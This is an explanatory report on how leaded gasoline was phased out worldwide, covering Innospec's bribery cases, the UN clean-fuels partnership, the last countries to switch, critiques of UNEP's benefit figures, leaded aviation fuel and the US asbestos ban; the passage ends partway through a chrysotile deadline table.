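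The Independent's *British chemical firm Innospec fined for Indonesia bribes* (2010) reported that Innospec was thought to have benefited by $770 million from bribes paid between February 2002 and December 2006. This figure is more than four times what Indonesia spent on TEL in that period, so it cannot be the gain from the Indonesian contracts. It might be Innospec's TEL revenue from all countries, but the newspaper does not explain the figure.

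### When Indonesia went unleaded

Indonesia missed at least three deadlines for going lead-free. The Jakarta Post gives 1999 as the original target, while the Innospec executive wrote that the country planned to go lead-free in 2000. The 1999 order set a deadline of January 2003. Unleaded fuel replaced leaded in greater Jakarta in 2001 and in other regions over the following years, but not nationwide. In 2004, Innospec's agent was fighting a switch due in January 2005.

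Pertamina stopped making leaded gasoline at every one of its refineries on July 1, 2006, and expected its stocks to run out by the end of the year, according to Petromindo's *Pertamina stops producing leaded gasoline* (2006). The SEC says that Indonesia converted in 2005. Perhaps the agency was going by the last orders of TEL, because refineries could have kept using additive they had already bought. July 2006 is the better date, about three and a half years after the legal deadline and six or seven years after the original target.

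### Kickbacks and a spoiled test in Iraq

In Iraq, Innospec began by paying the government rather than individuals. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United Nations restricted Iraqi trade but let the country sell oil to buy food, medicine and essential supplies. Under this Oil-for-Food Program, Iraqi ministries secretly demanded that suppliers pay back 10 percent of each contract. Innospec won five TEL contracts worth $45.8 million. It added 10 percent to its prices without telling the UN and paid $1.85 million in kickbacks on three of the contracts. The American-led invasion of 2003 began before Iraqi officials could collect on the last two, so Innospec kept the extra 10 percent as profit.

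Innospec kept bribing individual officials after the program ended. In October 2005 its agent, Ousama Naaman, reported that officials wanted 2 percent of a shipment before they would arrange payment. "Otherwise, our business will stop and we will lose the market," he wrote. Innospec approved the bribe. It also paid for officials' trips abroad, including a honeymoon in Thailand for one who, according to the SEC, had helped the company in a British court case.

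By 2006 Innospec faced competition in Iraq, where the oil ministry was about to test MMT, made by Ethyl Corporation, the original seller of TEL. Innospec's executives feared that a good result would cut Iraq's purchases of TEL in 2008. They approved $105,000 for Naaman in September 2006, officially for technical support and security. In February 2007 he sent them the ministry's report and boasted that he had made the test fail "against all odds". He asked for another $50,000, which he said the result had cost him, and Innospec paid.

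Paul Jennings, then chief executive, later admitted conspiring to corrupt the test, as the Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd* (2012) records. It is less certain that anyone in Iraq took the money. The SEC said in its second complaint that Naaman had kept some or all of it. Judge Andrew Goymer, whose sentencing remarks Vitou and Kovalevsky published in *Supersize me* (2014), said that the executives had meant to sabotage the test "even if this result wasn't achieved". MMT may have failed on its merits, with Naaman claiming the credit.

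Iraq did not adopt MMT, and in January 2008 it signed a second long-term contract for TEL. The American investigation stopped that deal before Innospec delivered anything.

### Fines and prison terms

On March 18, 2010, Innospec's British subsidiary pleaded guilty in London to corrupting Indonesian officials, and its American parent pleaded guilty in Washington to bribery and fraud in Iraq. The company agreed to pay $40.2 million. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *United States v. Innospec, Inc. (D.D.C. 2010)*, $14.1 million was a US criminal fine, $11.2 million went to the SEC and $12.7 million was the British fine. The remaining $2.2 million settled an unrelated matter over chemical sales to power plants in Cuba.

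The prosecutors had agreed that the penalties could exceed $400 million in the United States and $150 million in Britain, but they settled for far less because they did not want to bankrupt the company. Lord Justice Thomas, who sentenced the British subsidiary, called its $12.7 million fine "wholly inadequate" and said that he would otherwise have set one in the tens of millions, according to FCPA Professor's *Lord Justice Thomas's Innospec Sentencing Remarks* (2010). He also ruled that the director of the Serious Fraud Office, the British agency that brought the case, had no power to agree a penalty with a defendant. He reluctantly imposed the $12.7 million because a larger fine would have threatened the company and its employees, who had done nothing wrong.

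The SEC calculated that Innospec made $60.1 million in profit on contracts it won with bribes and kickbacks. The settlement took two thirds of that. The company had also spent more than $32 million on its internal investigation and on cooperating with the authorities, so the case probably cost it somewhat more than it had gained on those contracts. A company that thought it might not be caught could still have considered the bribes worthwhile.

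Courts in London and Jakarta also sentenced individuals, as the Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd* case page sets out:

| Person | Role | Court | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis Kerrison | Chief executive until 2005 | London, 2014 | 4 years in prison, reduced to 3 on appeal |
| Paul Jennings | Chief executive from 2005 | London, 2014 | 2 years in prison |
| Miltiades Papachristos | Regional sales director, Asia Pacific | London, 2014 | 18 months in prison |
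| David Turner | Head of the TEL business | London, 2014 | 16 months, suspended, and 300 hours of unpaid work |
| Willy Sebastian Lim | Agent in Indonesia | Jakarta, 2015 | 3 years in prison and a fine |
| Suroso Atmomartoyo | Refinery director at Pertamina | Jakarta, 2015 | 5 years in prison and a fine |

Turner and Jennings pleaded guilty, and Turner testified against Kerrison and Papachristos, who did not. The jury acquitted Kerrison and Papachristos of a conspiracy covering all of Innospec's products but convicted them of one limited to TEL. Both appealed, partly because prosecutors had added the narrower charge only after all the evidence had been heard. The Court of Appeal thought the addition unnecessary but not unfair, and upheld the convictions in September 2014. It shortened Kerrison's sentence because the trial judge had started from five years for him but only four for Jennings,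 who had held the same job and had been involved in bribery in two countries.

### How much of the delay came from bribery

British officials and judges blamed the company for the delay in Indonesia. The Serious Fraud Office claimed in *Two More Guilty in Innospec Conspiracy Trial* (2014) that the two men had "significantly" extended the sale of leaded fuel. Goymer called the delay "a direct consequence" of the company's actions. But the courts did not have to determine how much delay the bribes caused, because a person is guilty of conspiracy to corrupt once he has agreed to the payments, whether or not they change anything. Kerrison's lawyers argued that the corruption largely reflected Indonesia's inability to upgrade its refineries. Fulford replied that whether the country could afford the upgrades was "essentially irrelevant". That was a sound answer to a plea for a shorter sentence,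 but it did not settle what caused the delay.

There is good evidence that refinery and funding problems delayed Indonesia's phase-out. In May 2005 Pertamina's marketing director said that operational, procurement and funding constraints would prevent the company from supplying unleaded gasoline nationwide that year, and he asked for more subsidies, according to The Jakarta Post's *Pertamina runs out of gas in unleaded fuel campaign* (2005). The newspaper printed the amount as $4 trillion to $5 trillion but must have meant rupiah, which would be roughly half a billion US dollars. The Balongan Blue Sky refinery opened that August, and Pertamina stopped making leaded gasoline ten months later. A poorly equipped refinery also slowed the phase-out in New Zealand, where nobody has shown that Octel paid bribes. Even the Innospec executive who totaled the Indonesian sales in 2006 told Jennings that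 the country had missed its target "for a number of reasons".

The evidence that bribery delayed Indonesia's phase-out is mainly timing. Innospec was paying the director general by the ton as the January 2003 deadline approached, and its agent was working against the next deadline, in January 2005. Indonesia missed both. But much of the money served other purposes. The payments to the Swiss account secured Pertamina's business against competitors such as the sellers of Chinese TEL, and US prosecutors said that Innospec bribed officials to buy more TEL than Indonesia needed. The excess would harm people if refiners used it, but buying it would not necessarily delay the phase-out.

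The two explanations also overlap. Officials who were paid by the ton had little reason to push for investment in refineries, so Pertamina's lack of equipment in 2005 may partly have resulted from earlier bribes. Nobody can divide the delay precisely without evidence on how Pertamina and the government made those investment decisions. Bribery plausibly added several months and perhaps a year or two, while problems with refineries and money probably account for most of the rest. Even one extra year mattered, because Indonesia was buying about 4,700 tons of TEL a year. Pure TEL is 64 percent lead by weight, so a year's supply contained up to 3,000 tons of lead.

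Bribery explains even less of the delay in Iraq. The bribes ended by 2008, yet Iraq had still not phased out leaded gasoline in 2016. By 2014 Innospec said it sold TEL for cars only to Algeria, so Iraq was either using old stocks or buying from someone else. Peeples mentions unconfirmed rumors of producers in China.

### The end of the automotive business

Innospec kept selling TEL after the convictions. Britain had banned leaded gasoline in 2000, but the company could still legally sell the additive abroad. In 2014 a vice president told Peeples that Algeria planned to stop using it the following year, but Algeria took longer. Innospec stopped selling automotive TEL on June 30, 2020, according to its *Form 10-K* for that year, but continued to make TEL for aircraft. Algeria's remaining stocks lasted another year.

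## How the last countries stopped selling leaded gasoline

In 2002, while Innospec was paying officials in Indonesia, 117 countries still sold leaded gasoline, and most of them were poor. Sub-Saharan Africa had stopped selling it by January 2006. By January 2011 only six countries still sold it, and it took another ten years for all six to stop.

### The UN partnership

Governments, oil companies, carmakers and environmental groups launched the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles at a UN summit in Johannesburg in September 2002. UNEP ran the partnership's office in Nairobi. An evaluation for EPA, *Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles* (Williams, Bertolino and colleagues, 2011), lists 118 partners, including BP America, American Honda, the trade association for makers of catalytic converters and several African environment ministries. Members paid no fee and had no formal duties,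 but Innospec did not join.

The partnership could not compel anyone to act. It had no penalty for missing a deadline or falsely claiming success, because the founders thought penalties would discourage governments from joining. A government declared itself unleaded by sending a letter to Nairobi. The staff compared these letters with a commercial fuel database and tested a few samples, but they never had representative data for any country. They relied partly on embarrassment, putting up a map at meetings that showed leaded countries in red and unleaded ones in blue. A few officials told the evaluators that they had acted partly to avoid falling behind their neighbors.

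The campaign against leaded gasoline had cost about $6 million by late 2011, not counting the partners' staff time or the cost of converting refineries. The $6 million is less than a third of what Innospec probably earned from Indonesia in a single year. The US government was the largest donor. Contracts with individual countries were often for $35,000 or less because small contracts needed less paperwork.

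In Kenya, the partnership trained 346 filling station attendants, ran a radio, television and newspaper campaign, and tested people's blood in and around Nairobi and in the countryside. A quarter of those tested had more than 100 micrograms of lead per liter, the level at which WHO then advised action. Most of them lived in Nairobi.

Officials in several countries wanted evidence from their own region, much as officials in New Zealand had. The partnership paid for tests or showed officials results from countries more like their own. In Thailand, for example, average blood lead in traffic police fell from 281 micrograms per liter in 1993 to 56 in 2000, while the country removed lead from its gasoline. Ghana's environment minister later told UNEP that public blood testing had helped make his country more determined. Nearly all the evidence that such tests changed minds comes from interviews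 with campaign participants, but their accounts were consistent.

The most common obstacle was the fear that unleaded fuel would wear out the valve seats of old engines. The same fear had kept EPA from imposing a complete ban in 1985. The partnership set up a working group on the question and published a report that treated the danger as a myth. This was a slight overstatement, because lead does protect very old cars driven in extreme conditions, according to Quartz, a news site. But few drivers were likely to notice a difference, and by 2002 the partnership could point to decades of experience in countries that had already switched.

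UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, said in 2021 that some opponents had threatened the agency's local partners, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*.

### Sub-Saharan Africa, 2001 to 2006

African governments agreed to give up leaded gasoline before the partnership existed. In June 2001 the World Bank, UNEP and EPA brought together officials, oil companies and campaigners in Dakar, Senegal, with money from IPIECA, an oil industry association. Representatives of 25 countries declared that they would phase out lead by 2005. At the time, Sudan was the only lead-free country in the region, because it had never used lead and sold low-octane fuel instead. Unleaded gasoline was also available in parts of South Africa, Namibia and Botswana. Smaller regional meetings then turned the declaration into plans, with a deadline of January 1, 2006.

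Most countries in the region had no refinery or bought much of their gasoline abroad. Switching is simple for an importer. The government tells its suppliers to send unleaded fuel, and distributors flush the old fuel out of their tanks and pipes. Williams and colleagues report that some countries did this within a few weeks. Switching also became easier as more countries did it, because unleaded gasoline became cheaper and more widely available on the world market.

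For a country that refines its own gasoline, how hard it is to stop adding lead depends on its refineries. The simplest, called skimming refineries, separate crude oil into its parts and upgrade them a little. Conversion refineries also break heavy molecules into lighter ones, so they have more ways to make high-octane fuel. A refinery that needs new equipment may take years to switch, while others can switch within months by buying better feedstock or making small changes. Oil engineers from the partnership's member companies worked out what IPIECA's technical director called "boutique solutions" for individual African refineries. Estimates of the cost in 2011 ranged from less than a tenth of a cent to 2 cents per liter.

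Governments could also use imports to pressure refineries. In its history of the campaign, UNEP describes a "market approach", in which its staff urged governments to buy unleaded fuel abroad if local producers refused to make it. A refinery that held out could lose its customers, including those in neighboring countries. A few refineries and traders determined what drivers in many countries could buy, so when they switched to unleaded, a whole group of countries switched too. Wanjiku Manyara of the Petroleum Institute of East Africa concluded that Africa "has the power to demand clean fuels from suppliers".

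All 49 countries in the region, with a combined population of 733 million, stopped refining and importing leaded gasoline by the end of 2005, according to EPA's fact sheet *Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles* (2007).

It is hard to say how much of this the partnership caused. David and Hazel Todd, consultants who evaluated it for UNEP in 2010, thought that without it Africa would have needed at least ten years instead of five. They called this estimate very conservative, but they based it on how little had happened before the Dakar meeting, not on a comparison with similar countries. This is weak evidence for the partnership's effect, because the Dakar declaration came before the partnership and the World Bank had been working on lead in African cities since 1998. Williams and colleagues did not test the partnership's effect, and took the campaign's success as their starting point.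 The safest reading is that the Dakar meeting and the partnership together saved several years.

The Todds also estimated that by the end of 2005 the switch was avoiding about 17,700 metric tons of "leaded fuel" a year. They must have meant lead, since that much fuel would be only 43 grams a year for each of the region's 411 million city dwellers. That much lead is believable, and is roughly a tenth of what American cars emitted each year at the peak.

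### The countries that took longest

In 2005 the partners set 2008 as the target for the whole world. They knew some countries would miss it, but hoped an early date would hurry the rest. Thirteen countries still used leaded gasoline in 2009. Williams and colleagues reproduce the partnership's plans for these countries without naming them. For one, the staff wanted to send an expert to look for temporary measures to use until the refinery was modernized. For another, they planned to hold a workshop "when the security situation improves". A third already sold only unleaded fuel and just needed a law banning leaded gasoline.

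By January 2011, only Afghanistan, Algeria, Iraq, Myanmar, North Korea and Yemen still sold leaded gasoline. Only Algeria had set a date to stop, 2013, according to *Leaded vehicular fuel and the global effort to eliminate*, a paper on what was holding countries back. Williams and colleagues nevertheless expected all six to stop by 2013. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group in the partnership, had already titled a press release *United Nations Declares Victory in Global Eradication of Leaded Gasoline* (2011). But all six countries still sold leaded gasoline in 2014, according to Quartz.

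These forecasts failed largely because the partnership worked by persuading officials, who in these countries were hard to reach or had little control over fuel. At least three of the six countries were in extreme political upheaval in 2011, and the partnership had to cancel workshops or could not enter.

In **North Korea**, UNEP's staff met officials who were eager to switch to unleaded gasoline. The main obstacle was probably the country's isolation, which limited trade and contact with foreign experts. International sanctions may also have made refinery equipment harder to buy, but UNEP does not mention them.

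**Myanmar** is the least documented case. Jane Akumu, who worked on UNEP's campaign, told Quartz only that political problems made lobbying difficult in all six countries. Myanmar's military rulers were under Western sanctions until 2012, and a state company ran the few old refineries, so money and equipment were probably scarce.

**Afghanistan** bought nearly all its gasoline abroad, and should have been able to switch as fast as the African importers. The partnership had paid for lead tests there in 2007. But the government was fighting a war and did not control all of its territory or borders, so it could not easily enforce rules on imports. These three countries had stopped by 2016.

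Some officials in **Yemen** wanted to end leaded gasoline. The country's Environment Protection Authority belonged to the partnership, which paid for studies of lead exposure there in 2005, and Yemen took part in regional meetings in 2006 and 2008. The phase-out still took another decade. The environmental agency could not rebuild a refinery, and from 2014 Yemen was in a civil war.

**Iraq** also had evidence of harm. LEAD Action News, the newsletter of an Australian campaign group, reported a 2010 study in which filling station workers had a median of 141 micrograms of lead per liter of blood, compared with 65 in people who did not work with lead. Iraq had state refineries and had suffered years of war, and Innospec had bribed Iraqi officials. Fighting with the Islamic State in 2014 and 2015 wrecked the country's largest refinery, at Baiji.

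Nobody has published reliable end dates for Yemen and Iraq. According to UNEP's history, both stopped before Algeria, which was the only country left by 2020, and DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) gives the same order. But the Algerian state newspaper Echaab (2021) reported that Rachid Nadil, the head of Algeria's fuel regulator, said that year that Iraq and Yemen still used leaded gasoline. Nadil may have been relying on an old list, and he had a reason to play down that Algeria was last. UNEP's order is more likely to be right, because Innospec said in 2014 that Algeria was its only remaining customer for automotive TEL. Still, a letter from a government at war is weak evidence that every filling station had switched.

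### Algeria

Algeria missed its 2013 phase-out target by eight years, even though it was at peace, exported oil and gas, and had a functioning government. Its officials had also attended a workshop on leaded gasoline in Tunis in 2008. Algeria was late mainly because its state refineries could not make enough high-octane gasoline without lead.

According to a student thesis by Lebloub at the University of Guelma, the components blended at the coastal Skikda refinery would not meet the octane standard without TEL, so the refinery had to change its recipe and add MTBE, a lead-free octane booster.

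The country was also short of gasoline of any kind. It made about 2.7 million tons in 2019 and used nearly 4 million, according to *L’Algérie exportera l’essence à partir de 2021*, a report from the state news agency APS. The state oil company, Sonatrach, was modernizing its northern refineries to close the gap. Algeria stopped importing gasoline in August 2020 as the rebuilt Algiers refinery increased its output, according to Petroleum Africa's *Sonatrach Achieves Record Refining Production* (2021).

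The end of leaded gasoline followed within a year:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Innospec stops selling TEL for cars |
| August 2020 | Algeria stops importing gasoline |
| September 2020 | The government announces that Sonatrach will stop making leaded gasoline |
| First half of 2021 | Original period for withdrawing the fuel from sale |
| June 21, 2021 | The energy minister announces that only unleaded gasoline will be on sale from July |
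| July 2021 | Filling stations stop selling leaded gasoline |
| August 30, 2021 | UNEP announces the worldwide end |

The last step took longer than planned because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Refineries had stopped making leaded gasoline in 2020, but the storage tanks still held some, and lead stuck to the tank walls. Distributors had to sell the old fuel before they could rinse the tanks and fill them with unleaded. Algerians drove less during the lockdowns, and gasoline consumption fell by 14 percent in 2020, so the old stock sold slowly. Nadil set October 2021 as the deadline for converting the country's 2,800 filling stations. The conversion finished about three months early.

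The government made the change easy for drivers. Unleaded gasoline cost 45 dinars a liter, the same as before, and the minister promised that older cars could use it, according to The Maghreb Times' *Algeria no more normal and super gasoline from this date* (2021). *Converting an engine running on leaded gasoline to an unleaded engine*, from the Algerian motoring site Cockpitdz, still warned that older engines needed lead to protect their valve seats.

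Algeria stopped selling leaded gasoline as soon as its rebuilt refineries could supply the whole country, and officials described the change as part of their policy of ending fuel imports. UNEP presents Algeria as the final success of a long campaign of persuasion, but the refinery rebuilding explains the sequence at least as well. Algeria had accepted the goal by 2011 but lacked the equipment for most of the next decade. The campaign may still have influenced what the refineries were built to make.

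### Where the figures of 1.2 million deaths and $2.4 trillion come from

When UNEP announced the end of leaded gasoline, it said that bans on the fuel prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year and save the world economy $2.45 trillion. Both figures come from a study that UNEP commissioned from Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield of California State University, Northridge. Their first version, completed in 2010, had a best estimate of $2.44 trillion. The study was reviewed by outside experts and published in the Journal of Environmental Health in December 2011. EPA was a leading member of the partnership, but it did not check the study's accuracy and declined to endorse its findings.

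Tsai and Hatfield did not measure benefits country by country. They collected estimates of what the United States had gained, chose the ones they considered most accurate, and scaled them up by the size of the economy:

Global benefit = US benefit × (world GDP ÷ US GDP)

This is the same as assuming that every country gains the same share of its income. The share is 4.27 percent in the published study, according to LEAD Action News. For the American economy, then about $14 trillion, that would be roughly $600 billion a year. EPA's estimate of $7.8 billion for 1986 covered only the last large cut in lead and fewer kinds of harm, so the two figures don't directly conflict. But the gap indicates how much these estimates depend on what economists include.

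Tsai and Hatfield gave a range of $1.74 trillion to $2.83 trillion around their best estimate, while the other global estimates they reviewed ran from $1 trillion to $6 trillion. Their range is probably too narrow, because it can't account for the error in assuming that the rest of the world resembles the United States. Countries differ in how many cars they have, how much lead was in their gasoline and how close people live to traffic. Scaling by income also gives poor people little weight. According to LEAD Action News, the study put Africa's benefit at $92 billion a year, less than 4 percent of the total, although the continent has about a seventh of the world's people.

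The estimates of avoided deaths are among the better supported. Down To Earth (2021), an Indian environmental magazine, puts them at 1,089,028 among adults and 125,403 among children each year. No method of this kind is precise enough to justify seven digits, but the order of magnitude is believable. If lead still causes about 3.5 million deaths a year, as modelers estimate, about a million avoided deaths would not be surprising. But both numbers depend on the link between lead and heart disease, and both would shrink if that link turned out to be weaker than assumed.

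The study's estimate of IQ points gained is more reliable than the monetary value it assigns to them. The estimate is about 322 million points a year. (The summary that Williams and colleagues reprint has "over 300,000", evidently an error.) With some 135 million births a year, that is about 2.4 points per child. Based on the pooled analysis that Lanphear cites, a gain of that size would correspond to a fall in blood lead of roughly 40 micrograms per liter, which is modest compared with the falls in American and Thai cities.

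Estimating what those points are worth in money is harder. Economists use American data on how much more people with higher scores earn. They scale by GDP to allow for lower wages elsewhere, but they still have to assume that a point raises earnings by the same percentage in a farming village as in an American city. People with higher scores earn more partly because they get jobs that would otherwise have gone to others, and that part of the gain cancels out when a whole generation's scores rise.

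The study's weakest estimate, which UNEP's history repeats, is that the end of leaded gasoline prevents about 58 million crimes a year. Researchers disagree about how much the decline in lead exposure contributed to the fall in American crime, since policing, drug markets and the age of the population changed in the same decades. Tsai and Hatfield applied the American relationship between lead and crime to countries with very different crime rates and police forces. A cautious estimate of the benefits would leave crime out.

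The common claim that leaded gasoline caused some 90 percent of human lead exposure is also doubtful. UN News' *Phase-out of leaded petrol brings huge health and cost benefits* attributed the figure to the research, but gasoline's share of American exposure in the 1970s was only about half. The higher figure may originally have described lead in the air, and any estimate of deaths or IQ loss based on it would be too high.

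The totals cover the whole world, including the United States, Japan and Europe, which removed most of the lead from their gasoline before 2002. So even if the totals are right, they do not measure what the UN partnership achieved, let alone Algeria's ban. UNEP blurred this when it announced that the "official end" of leaded gasoline would prevent more than 1.2 million deaths, most of which were already being prevented every year before Algeria stopped selling it.

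The same announcement caused a second misunderstanding. UNEP opened by saying the phase-out would prevent 1.2 million deaths "and save USD 2.45 trillion a year", so a reader could take the deaths as a total and only the money as yearly. Lai (2021) repeated the wording in *Era of Leaded Petrol Officially Over as UN Declares Milestone Victory* for Earth.Org. Later in the announcement, UNEP states that the deaths are per year, and DW and Quartz reported them that way.

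## Uses that outlasted the bans in the United States

UNEP's 2021 announcement covered only fuel for road vehicles. American pilots burned an estimated 180 million gallons of leaded gasoline in 2023, 27 years after the United States banned it for cars. EPA banned chrysotile in 2024, with deadlines as late as 2036, and three American companies still use it to make chlorine. Both are residual uses, which a government allows to continue after a general ban. They usually survive because there is no drop-in substitute, meaning a replacement that works in existing equipment without redesign. Poorly equipped refineries explain much of the delay in Indonesia and Algeria, but the United States has not finished either, even though it had the money and the engineers.

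### Why small aircraft still use leaded gasoline

Leaded gasoline still fuels aircraft with piston engines, such as training planes, small private planes and some helicopters, but not airliners, which burn lead-free jet fuel. About 175,000 piston-engine aircraft are active in the United States, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). Most use a grade called 100LL, short for "100-octane low lead". It has less lead than older aviation fuels but may still contain about 2 grams per gallon, roughly as much as American car gasoline did in 1973. At that concentration, the aircraft release up to about 380 metric tons of lead a year, or 0.2 percent of what American cars released at the peak.

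An aircraft engine has to be light but powerful. Designers get more power from each cylinder by compressing the fuel and air harder or by forcing in more air with a turbocharger, but both raise the heat and pressure that cause knock. The risk is greatest at takeoff, when the engine runs at full power and the pilot cannot safely ease off as a driver could. Modern car engines detect knock and delay the spark, while most light aircraft engines have fixed ignition timing and depend on the fuel to prevent knock.

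Less powerful engines need less octane, and many may use UL94, an unleaded 94-octane fuel. One airport described in the National Academies' *Transitioning to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) sold 159,536 gallons of it in the year to October 2024, about a fifth of its aviation gasoline sales. High-performance aircraft need more octane than UL94 has.

The FAA has worked on unleaded fuels since the early 1990s. An industry research council evaluated 279 experimental fuels and tested nearly 80 unleaded blends in engines. In July 2026 the FAA concluded that a drop-in replacement for 100LL was "not feasible". This is partly because an unleaded fuel cannot meet a technical standard written for a leaded one. But a committee advising the agency in 2012 thought the industry would probably have switched already if any unleaded fuel had matched 100LL in every engine and storage tank.

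### How certification slows a replacement

Pilots may generally use only fuels that the FAA has approved for their model of aircraft and engine. A fuel developer can get this approval through a supplemental type certificate, which permits a change to an existing design. The developer must show that each model still meets the safety rules with the new fuel, but not that the fuel matches the performance of 100LL or is safe for the trucks, pumps and tanks that deliver it. The developer keeps the test data and sells the certificate to aircraft owners.

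Congress ordered an alternative in 2018, now called fleet authorization. The FAA leads the tests, which also cover distribution equipment. Owners do not have to buy a certificate. The fuel also needs a specification from ASTM International, a standards body whose members include fuel producers, distributors and aircraft makers. By the summer of 2026, no fuel had completed this process.

Even after an unleaded fuel is approved, every aircraft still needs at least a new label by the fuel tank, a supplement to the flight manual and a logbook entry. Some may also need new pistons, different ignition timing or even a new engine, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's report *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework*.

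Three high-octane fuels were competing in the summer of 2026:

| Fuel | Developer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| G100UL | General Aviation Modifications, Inc. (GAMI) | Certificate since 2022 for all spark-ignition airplane engines; on sale at four airports |
| 100R | Swift Fuels | Certificate for more than 1,200 engine models; fleet authorization expected in 2027 |
| UL100E | LyondellBasell and VP Racing | Still in testing; fleet authorization expected in 2027 |

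G100UL has the broadest approval and the most reported problems. In June 2024 the aircraft maker Cirrus warned that the fuel could degrade the sealant in its tanks. That December a California mechanic reported that in his own tests the fuel damaged paint, and that rubber seals swelled after soaking in it for five or six days. GAMI recommends seals made of other materials. Investigators have struggled to explain the sealant damage, because it may depend on how a manufacturer prepared the surface as well as on the fuel. In March 2025 the FAA asked pilots, mechanics and fuel sellers to report good and bad experiences, as described in AVweb's *FAA Asks For User Input On High-Octane Unleaded Fuel*. GAMI is now seeking an ASTM specification, having previously relied on its own, which left airports and distributors with less independent evidence about the risk.

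According to the FAA, Swift's long list of approved engines covers aircraft that could already use UL94, so it does little yet for the engines that keep 100LL on the market.

UL94 has also had problems. In October 2023 the University of North Dakota, which trains pilots, reported that valve seats were wearing down in engines that used it. The engine maker, Lycoming, found that the fuel might contribute to the wear under certain conditions but could not isolate a cause. The UN partnership had treated the same fear about cars as a myth, and it was right about nearly all of them. But aircraft engines spend far more of their time at high power than car engines do, so the long experience with cars is a poor guide to how aircraft engines will wear.

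The new fuels may also be incompatible with one another. Each either mixes with 100LL or is intended to, but no developer supports mixing its fuel with a rival's. Many airports can store only one kind of aviation gasoline. If neighboring airports chose different fuels, a pilot could land with a half-full tank and find nothing safe to add. Airport managers therefore have good reason to wait and see what others buy. AOPA counted only 212 airports that sold unleaded aviation gasoline.

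### The end dates for leaded aviation fuel

In 2024 Congress directed the FAA to help eliminate leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska, where many people depend on small aircraft and fuel deliveries come in summer. This is a goal, not yet a ban, and the FAA expects that ending 100LL will require federal regulations, which it has not yet proposed. EPA's formal finding in 2023 that lead from aircraft engines endangers public health gives the FAA the authority to regulate the fuel and obliges it to set fuel standards.

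The schedule is tight and looks likely to slip by a few years. The FAA wants the market to gain experience with the new fuels until mid-to-late 2028, which would leave little more than two years to convert every airport and aircraft outside Alaska. In July 2026 its outgoing deputy administrator, Chris Rocheleau, suggested that the work could continue past 2030. AIN's *FAA Releases Plan for Smooth and Safe Transition to Unleaded Avgas* (2026), a trade report, also warned that the deadline might move.

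The European Union instead regulates the additive, tetraethyl lead (TEL). Since May 1, 2025, companies there have needed an authorization to use TEL, for example to blend it into aviation gasoline. This restricts who may make leaded fuel in the EU but does not by itself stop pilots from burning it.

Earthjustice, an environmental law group, complained that the FAA's draft plan left out the health effects of delay. Some of the best evidence of those effects comes from car racing.

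### Leaded racing fuel and deaths among the elderly

The 1996 ban exempted racing cars too. NASCAR, which runs the main American stock-car races, used leaded fuel until 2007, when it switched to unleaded although no law required it to. In *The Effect of Leaded Gasoline on Elderly Mortality*, Hollingsworth and Rudik (2021) used the switch as a natural experiment, testing whether health near the tracks improved after 2007 compared with health elsewhere. They found that leaded racing fuel had raised lead levels in the air, the rate of elevated blood lead and the death rate among elderly people.

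Such clear evidence is hard to get from ordinary traffic. When American drivers gave up leaded gasoline, most did so by buying cars with catalytic converters, so other pollutants fell along with the lead. NASCAR changed its fuel without similarly cleaning up the rest of the exhaust. Hollingsworth and Rudik could therefore rule out explanations based on other pollutants or on differences in income and social status. They describe their results as the first causal estimates linking leaded gasoline to adult deaths. This supports the global estimates of deaths from lead, which rest mostly on studies that compare people with more and less lead in their bodies.

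The racing study calculated from the extra deaths that each gram of lead added to gasoline did more than $1,100 of damage. That figure is hard to apply to aviation. At 2 grams per gallon, a gallon of 100LL would do more than $2,000 of harm, and all the 100LL sold in the United States would do about $400 billion a year. The global study that UNEP commissioned implied a benefit of roughly $600 billion a year from removing lead from all American road fuel, which had released hundreds of times as much lead, so the two figures are very unlikely to both be right. A race puts a lot of exhaust into one neighborhood in an afternoon, while an aircraft spreads much of its lead over long distances, so a gram from an aircraft probably reaches fewer people. The racing study is a better guide to the harm near busy small airports, where engines idle, warm up and take off all day.

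### The asbestos ban of 1989

EPA first tried to ban asbestos in 1989, with a rule that would have ended almost all uses in stages. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

The judges objected to how EPA had chosen its remedy, though they did not dispute that asbestos was dangerous. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the agency to pick the least burdensome measure that would protect people adequately, and *Asbestos Ban Under Fire* (2025) explains that the court thought EPA had not done so. To justify a ban, the agency would have had to show that milder measures, such as warning labels or exposure limits, were not enough. The court also faulted EPA for neglecting the dangers of likely substitutes.

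Few bans could pass such a test, because EPA would have had to evaluate the alternatives for each product. The agency largely gave up using this part of the law, according to *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Companies could keep using chrysotile in brakes, gaskets and chlorine plants for another three decades.

Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. EPA must now decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If it does, EPA must regulate it as far as necessary to remove that risk, but can consider cost when choosing among measures and setting deadlines. The chrysotile ban of March 2024 was the first rule EPA completed under the revised law, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban*.

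### Chrysotile in chlorine plants

Manufacturers make chlorine by running an electric current through salt water, which also yields hydrogen and caustic soda. Many plants put a porous sheet, called a diaphragm, between the two electrodes. It keeps the chlorine away from the caustic soda and from the hydrogen, which can ignite when mixed with chlorine. Chrysotile makes a good diaphragm because it withstands these chemicals. When EPA issued the ban, eight plants, owned by Olin, OxyChem and Westlake, still used chrysotile diaphragms. The fiber came mainly from Brazil.

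The companies had two substitutes. A non-asbestos diaphragm works much like the old one but contains more PFAS, a group of very persistent synthetic chemicals that EPA also wants to reduce. A membrane saves electricity and steam but is a much bigger conversion. EPA banned imports of chrysotile for diaphragms as soon as the rule took effect, and set the other deadlines according to the substitute:

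| Deadline | Plants that must stop using chrysotile |
|---|---|
| May 28, 2029 | All five that are changing to non-asbestos diaphragms, and the first of OxyChem's three membrane conversions |
| May 25, 2032 | OxyChem's second membrane conversion |
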